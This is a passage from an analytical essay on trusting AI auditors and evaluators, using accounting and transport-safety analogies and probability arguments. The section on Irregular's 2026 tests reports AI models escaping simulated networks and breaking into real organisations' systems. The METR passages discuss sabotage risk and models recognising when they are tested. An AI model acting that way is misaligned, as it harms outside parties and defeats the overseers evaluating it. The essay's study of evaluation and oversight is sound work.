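The figures alone can't show whether inspection improves audits, but Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors in countries whose governments blocked its inspections. Auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in its controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. The threat of inspection seems to have made auditors more willing to give their clients bad news.

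Auditors can also cheat the inspectors. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly through former PCAOB employees it had hired. Its staff then reviewed the files for some of those audits again. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government would give final approval to its standards. Until it exists, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of the quality of audits. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers.

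The small size of the field would help such a body. Suppose an inspector recognizes half of the bad audits it examines. If it examines one audit in five, a careless auditor has a 10% chance of being caught on each bad audit, and about a 41% chance of being caught at least once in five. With only a few frontier audits each year, the inspector could examine all of them, which would raise the chance over five bad audits to about 97%.

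The lack of agreed standards is a bigger obstacle. An inspector could easily check whether METR documented its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and whether its conclusions went beyond its evidence, but would have much less basis for declaring one of METR's three ways of scoring the cheating correct. According to Citizen Portal, a California Chamber of Commerce representative similarly called AB 1405 premature because the field had no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a register without them "will breed distrust". The new inspection body would also have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the auditors and the developers.

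This is a good reason for a new body to start with what it can judge. It could publish which auditors omitted their limits or claimed more than they had tested, and leave disputed methods open until the field settles them. The body need not cost much at first. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimates that running an earlier version of the state's register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The PCAOB's 2025 budget was about $400 million.

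An inspector also has to answer to someone. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, appoints the PCAOB's members and approves its budget and standards. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the provision did not survive in the Senate. A body that upset AI companies could also be threatened with abolition.

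### Box-ticking

Some people worry that rules will reduce AI audits to checking paperwork. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". A company that expects an audit will produce the records that auditors look for, and may put more effort into them than into the safety they are meant to show.

Illinois's law is open to this because its audits mainly check whether a developer has written a safety framework and followed it. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover but lets the developer choose most of the content. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to spend one hour before each release testing whether the model helps with biological weapons. An auditor could truthfully report that the developer complied, although an hour is far too short.

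The act gives a good auditor some room to do more. Her report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real power. If she finds that the head of safety learned of a release from the news, she can report that even if every required document exists. She must also describe any serious departure from the requirements and recommend improvements.

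Checklists are also useful for confirming hard facts that auditors judge well, such as whether a company ran its tests before release. They do harm when readers mistake a completed checklist for a judgement about safety. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and change the scope of an audit when problems emerge. A regulator could encourage this by requiring each report to include the most serious problem the auditor found outside the checklist, or a statement that she looked and found none.

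### Obeying a finding or explaining a refusal

Developers should not have to act on every finding. A reviewer may be wrong, and a duty to obey her would give her authority over decisions about risk that her knowledge does not entitle her to make. But if a developer can ignore a finding without comment, the public learns nothing from the disagreement.

American transport safety offers a middle course. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations but can't order anyone to follow them. The Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation it receives from the board, saying whether it will act and, if not, why. The board says recipients act on more than 80% of its recommendations. That record is partly due to the board's reputation, and no reviewer of AI systems has yet had time to build a similar one.

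Requiring companies to explain themselves can produce empty explanations. British listed companies must follow a governance code or explain why they haven't. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 of them between 1998 and 2004 and found that many gave standard phrases instead of reasons. An AI developer's reply should therefore address the specific finding and state what evidence would change its decision. If publishing the reason would help an attacker, the developer can give it to a regulator and publicly state that it refused.

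METR's reviews of Anthropic show how far voluntary practice has developed. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of the company's risk reports between 28 October 2025 and 5 November 2026. The first covered a pilot report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed parts of the argument, and Anthropic released its report with a separate critique by its own staff. In March 2026 METR again accepted the overall conclusion, for Claude Opus 4.6, but warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the evidence.

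In these reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but criticised some of its reasoning. Such criticism matters because a company may reuse an argument for its next model, which could be more capable. An argument that depends on tests a model can recognise gets weaker as models get better at recognising them, even if it led to the right answer the first time. Anthropic therefore owes a reply to criticism of its reasoning as well as its verdict.

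The later reviews each covered one section of a report and came out months after the report did. METR published its review of the automated research section of the February 2026 report in May. Its reviews of two sections of the August report followed on 20 October and 5 November. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. METR had tested that model before its release, but those two reviews came too late to affect the decision. They could still influence the next report.

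Since February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy has provided for outside experts to publicly review its risk reports in some circumstances, but it does not require the company to follow their advice. OpenAI went further after the gpt-oss review and published its reasons for rejecting some of the recommendations. Anthropic could publish METR's criticisms with its replies, so that readers could check which arguments had changed in the next risk report.

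Developers should act on two kinds of finding, not just explain their response. If a reviewer finds a fault that the developer promised would lead it to hold back a model, the developer should keep that promise. If a reviewer shows that a published claim is false, the developer should correct it. Illinois's law gives this second duty some legal force by banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A company would struggle to claim good faith if its own auditor had already shown that a statement was wrong.

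### Protecting reviewers without excusing them

Reviewers take legal risks too. A tester who tries to make a public chatbot help with a crime may break the company's terms of use, lose her account or face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argue that these risks deter independent research. They ask companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing what they find. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

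The EU code contains such a promise. Signatories give some outside evaluators free access to their models and agree not to retaliate against them for testing the models or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, which normally can't let the company delay publication by more than 30 business days. This protects testers better than the approval rule in OpenAI's 2025 contracts did.

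The objection to legal protection is that a reviewer who can't be sued can approve a dangerous system without reading the evidence and lose only her reputation. Brundage and colleagues accept the concern. They want protection to depend on auditors following established good practice and to avoid a "liability gap".

Much of the conflict disappears if the law distinguishes between the people who might sue. A developer should not be able to sue a careful tester for embarrassing it. The law can bar that suit without limiting claims by a hospital that relied on a tester's negligent report or a patient harmed by a careless approval.

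Unlimited liability to everyone would still drive reviewers away. Suppose a small firm charges $200,000 for an audit and has a 2% chance of negligently missing a fault that causes $20 million of harm. Its expected liability is $400,000, twice the fee, so it may refuse the work. If it accepts, it may keep to a checklist, because a completed checklist is easier to defend in court than a bold judgement. Germany addresses this problem in financial auditing by capping the liability of a listed company's auditor for ordinary negligence at €16 million.

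In the AI example, a cap of $2 million leaves $18 million of the harm to be paid for. The developer should pay it, since it built the system and earned most of the money. If the auditor's approval shielded the developer from liability, the people who were hurt would bear that loss themselves. Early versions of SB 813 came close to allowing this, because they would have given developers a defence in some injury lawsuits if a designated body had certified their systems.

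Under the version that California enacted, according to GovBuddy, a court in a lawsuit over harm may consider as evidence that a company was audited to a recognised standard, but the audit does not settle the case. A jury could give credit to a company that hired a demanding auditor and fixed the problems she found, and very little to one that filed the report without reading it.

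## When to withdraw or restore trust in a reviewer

A lawsuit can take years, and a client has to decide much sooner whether to keep relying on a reviewer who got something wrong. Suppose the medical director bought the note-drafting system on her three clinicians' advice. Eight months later, a hospital pharmacist notices that the drafts often leave out allergies that patients mention in phone consultations, a fault the clinicians had not reported.

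The clinicians may be less skilled than they claimed, or they may have approved notes they never read. The vendor may have changed the software since the review. Or the clinicians may have assured the hospital that the system copes with poor phone lines, which is a question for a sound engineer. The director should respond differently in each case.

| What went wrong | What to stop relying on | What to keep |
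|---|---|---|
| A pattern of errors | The reviewer's verdicts on the subject where she errs | Her verdicts on subjects where her record is good |
| A breach of integrity | The reviewer altogether | Only findings that someone else can reproduce |
| A verdict that expired when the system changed | That verdict | Everything else |
| A claim beyond her field | That claim | Her verdicts within her field |

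An error should usually lower trust in a reviewer only on the subject where it occurred, because skill varies so much from task to task. Clinicians who miss allergies may still be excellent at spotting wrong doses, and wrongly vouching for a phone line doesn't make a clinician worse at reading notes. But if she keeps making such claims and won't withdraw them, the director should doubt whether she can tell what she knows from what she is guessing, and that doubt applies to all her work.

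A dishonest reviewer can falsify any verdict, including those she is competent to give. Di Nucci argues that an expert corrupted by a drug company's money has sold her expertise or rented it out, and "either way, it's gone". He asks whether she stops being an expert when she takes the money or when we find out. For a client, the date she took the money matters, since she may have distorted every verdict after it. Her evidence can still be useful if someone else can verify it. If a corrupt tester found a way to break into a system, and an engineer can repeat the attack, the developer should fix the vulnerability.

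### Telling bad luck from incompetence

Suppose a reviewer says that she misses 5% of faulty systems. The hospital group gives her 20 systems that it knows to be faulty, and she approves three of them. At the rate she claims, she should miss one on average, and the chance of missing exactly k is

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k systems out of 20. She would miss none 36% of the time, one 38% and two 19%. Three or more misses would occur by chance about 7.5% of the time, and four or more about 1.6%. Three misses could therefore be bad luck, while four would be hard to explain that way.

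The director's earlier opinion also matters. Say she thought there was a 10% chance that the reviewer misses 20% of faulty systems, and a 90% chance that the claimed 5% was right. Three misses raise that 10% to about 28%, and four raise it to about 65%. After three misses, it makes sense to test the reviewer on another 20 faulty systems. A reviewer who misses 5% would miss three or more of those only 7.5% of the time, but one who misses 20% would do so 79% of the time.

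Catching all 20 faulty systems does not prove that a reviewer's miss rate is as low as she claims. If she missed 14% of faulty systems, nearly three times the rate she claims, she would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20.

These figures assume that each miss is a separate mistake. If all three systems lost allergies in the same way, the reviewer may have one bad habit that she can correct. The hospital also shouldn't judge her by the faults that turn up in everyday use. Nobody uses the systems she rejected, so nobody learns whether they were faulty, and almost every fault found this way will be one she missed.

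### Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million over several years, and it went bankrupt the next month. As regulators began asking questions, Andersen staff shredded large quantities of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies in the United States.

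Hundreds of Andersen's clients left before the verdict, though few had any evidence that their own audits were bad. Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey later studied about 1,000 large companies and found that Andersen's clients were no more likely to have had to correct their accounts than clients of the other big firms, so the departures were excessive as a response to errors.

Withdrawing trust makes more sense as a response to a loss of integrity. Investors rely on an auditor's word because they can't see the working papers, and Arthur Andersen's staff had destroyed some of the papers from its Enron audits. In June 2001 the firm had also paid a $7 million penalty over its audits of another client, Waste Management, after the Securities and Exchange Commission accused it of knowingly or recklessly issuing false reports. Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich found that the share prices of Andersen's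 other clients fell in the days after it admitted the shredding.

Still, the firm employed about 85,000 people, most of whom had nothing to do with Enron. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned its conviction, because the trial judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong. By then almost nothing remained of the firm, and the largest companies had only four big auditors to choose from.

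AI has few established evaluators, so losing one would do more damage than in a field with many. Clients who suspect dishonesty should first find out who took part in it. If one tester invented results and her colleagues reported her, clients can drop her and keep the organisation. If her managers knew, they should drop the organisation.

### Verdicts that expire

If the clinicians read the notes in January and the vendor installed new speech-recognition software in March, the director has no reason to blame them, because their verdict was about a system the hospital no longer uses. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption behind them stops being true. They recommend thorough periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture. A new release or a serious incident would prompt an extra review, and automated monitoring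 would cover whatever changes from day to day.

The hospital could write a simpler version into its agreement with the clinicians. Their approval might lapse when:

- the vendor replaces the model or changes the instructions it runs on;
- doctors start using the system with patients or in settings that the clinicians did not test;
- the rate of serious errors in regular samples rises above the board's limit;
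- a year has passed.

Vendors update software so often that if every small change voided the approval, the hospital would seldom have a valid one. But a vendor that could decide which changes were material would have a reason to call them minor. The vendor could instead report every change and let the hospital check a fresh sample of notes. If the rate of serious errors is still 2%, a sample of 200 notes will contain eight or more serious errors about 5% of the time, so eight would be a reasonable threshold for starting a new review. The hospital would still need the yearly review, because a sample of this size would detect a doubling of the error rate only a little more than half the time.

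A verdict can also become unreliable because AI systems have become too capable for the test. In May 2026, the nonprofit METR added a notice to the page for its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The notice does not affect METR's results for weaker models, but it means that precise figures for the strongest ones are unreliable.

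Warnings also expire. If a reviewer rejected a system for losing allergy information and the vendor has since fixed the fault, the vendor deserves a new review. A reviewer who knows that a vendor is still advertising her old approval should object publicly, because buyers will assume she stands by it.

### The misconfigured tests of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers had to decide how far to trust Irregular, a partner whose tests had harmed outsiders. Irregular is a security company that builds simulated networks in which developers measure how well their models can hack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had left Irregular's simulations and broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of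 what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular.

On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had broken into a real website during Irregular's tests. Meta reported a similar breach, and Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems. Constantin (2026) noted in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular had told the developers in late July, while they informed the public one at a time.

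Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records after the Hugging Face attack, and notified Irregular on 27 July. Irregular quickly passed the news on to OpenAI, two days later, but only after a client had discovered the problem.

Anthropic admitted that both companies could have checked the internet connection and read the logs more carefully, and said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, which interviewed Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo, attributed the incident to human error. Irregular's engineers had given a fictional company a name that matched a real website. Irregular said the models strayed in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it typically runs thousands before a model's release. If the rate were one in 10,000, running 5,000 simulations would carry a 39% chance of at least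 one breach.

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them after asking partners to adopt precautions. Its announcement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), lists these precautions, including no internet access by default, a check of the setup before every test and live monitoring. The announcement does not name Irregular. OpenAI promised to review its approach to third-party testing and said it would continue the partnership. Irregular shut down the faulty test, expanded its manual checks and set up an internal team to challenge its security assumptions. It also cut the tested models off from the internet entirely, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

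The mistake was more about how safely Irregular ran its tests than how well it judged the models. A developer could reasonably stop trusting Irregular's assurance that a test is sealed and still accept its results on hacking ability, as long as it excludes the attempts in which a model reached the real internet.

How many mistakes Irregular made is less clear. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* states that all the public disclosures referred to one issue from a single test scenario. If so, four companies' announcements are evidence of one fault. But Anthropic wrote that its three incidents each involved a different scenario. Irregular could easily correct one careless choice of name, but leaks from several scenarios would suggest a weakness in how it set up its tests.

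Outsiders can't settle this because Irregular published no total. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward as saying that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". He noted that the post gave no dates, named no one responsible for the fixes, and included no criteria for checking them. Irregular had some reason for restraint, since its clients were still preparing their own statements when it first learned of the problem. It may also have told them more in private.

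Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar failure in late July and handled it more openly. It had deliberately given models internet access but had not told them clearly how they could use it, and some took unauthorised actions online. The institute noticed three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour. In its report, it named the models, counted the incidents, said when it detected them and promised an independent review. This gives a client much more to check than Irregular did, though it does not make the institute's tests safer.

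### METR's corrected estimates

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its time-horizon estimates. The correction reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

METR fits a curve to each model's results to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. A leftover setting in the calculation had made the curves too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so METR had overstated what those models could do.

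Later that month METR (2026) published a long explanation, in which a staff member reasoned that one clear mistake might mean there were others. He tried different curves, checked how noise in the human completion times might distort the results, and left out the tasks that are publicly available online. Leaving out those tasks cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about seven. Most of the alternatives he tried lowered the recent estimates, but the new figures generally stayed within METR's published margins of error, which often allow for a factor of two in either direction.

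A reader who had taken those margins seriously had little to revise, and the mistake was no reason to stop relying on METR's other work. METR also publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. But they can't examine most of the tasks, which METR keeps private so that developers can't train models on them.

### Punishing candour and silencing critics

A client who drops a reviewer after any error gives reviewers a reason to hide their errors. Suppose two testers each make five mistakes in a year, and one publishes all five while the other admits to one. A client who picks the tester with fewer published mistakes will hire the less honest one. It would be better to treat a mistake that a reviewer finds and reports herself as much less serious than one that someone else finds.

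Pilots in the United States who accidentally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days to a programme that NASA runs. The protection does not cover deliberate violations or crimes. An AI client could likewise excuse reviewers' honest errors and still stop using any who invent results.

The opposite danger is that a developer attacks a reviewer because it dislikes her verdict. Before Enron collapsed, Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Arthur Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in early 2001 Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron's accounts. It would have been a mistake to treat the client's complaint as evidence against Bass.

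AI evaluators are also exposed to this kind of pressure. NPR reports that, without uniform rules, they have less power than the companies they assess. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, October 2026) summarises a report that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over evaluators' publications because they feared for their trade secrets. A company with such control could delay a reviewer from publishing a correction of her own mistake, then criticise her for being slow to admit it.

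Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some critics have attacked evaluators for their ties to effective altruism. A complaint about ties or motives may be fair, but it doesn't identify an error in a verdict.

A competent reviewer can have a poor record by chance. If 20 reviewers each have a 5% chance of missing any given faulty system, and each has reviewed 20 faulty systems, there is a 79% chance that at least one has missed three or more. A developer who looks for the worst record will therefore usually find a bad one, and may present it as proof of incompetence.

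So when a vendor attacks a reviewer, the director should ask the vendor to name a specific mistake that someone else can check. She should also ask whether it objected to the same method when the result was favourable. If the vendor praised the clinicians' first report and called their method unsound only after the second, she has good reason to be suspicious. But she should still check the alleged mistake, because a vendor with selfish motives may be right.

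### What restoring trust requires

How a reviewer can regain trust depends on why she lost it. If she made a claim outside her field, she can publicly withdraw it and bring in someone who knows the subject. If her verdict has expired, she only has to repeat the review.

A reviewer who has made a pattern of errors should explain the cause, change her method and search her earlier verdicts for the same mistake. That search needs to be wide, because a smaller one can miss cases. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 test records. *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that a later scan of roughly 481 million found a fourth incident, from January, that the first review had missed. It helps if somebody else does part of the searching, and Anthropic has said it plans an independent review by METR.

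The reviewer then has to pass a new test that somebody else sets. Catching all 20 faulty systems in a test can't rule out a miss rate of 14%. By the same reasoning, she would need to catch 59 in a row to show that her rate is below 5%. Even an excellent reviewer who misses only 2% would do that about 30% of the time. A longer test that allows a few misses would be fairer to her and just as informative for the client.

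A test of skill can't restore trust after a breach of integrity, because the reviewer may have been skilled all along. The client has to put checks on anything the reviewer could falsify. She might return as a junior member of a team, where a colleague re-reads all her notes for several months and a random sample after that. If the reviewer is an organisation, it would have to remove the people responsible and let an outsider examine the verdicts they signed. Some clients may reasonably decide that this costs more than hiring someone else.

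Irregular plans to publish a white paper on running cyber tests safely, but it could write a good one without following it. Its clients would learn more from a count of all the incidents, a dated list of fixes, and an outside team's attempt to get a model out of the new simulations.

The medical director investigates the missing allergies and learns that the fault began with the vendor's March update. She treats the clinicians' approval as expired and has doctors type the notes from phone consultations themselves for now. She also finds that the clinicians never listened to a phone call, although they wrote that the system works equally well by phone. The clinicians withdraw that claim, and she hires them again to review the new version, this time with a sound engineer.
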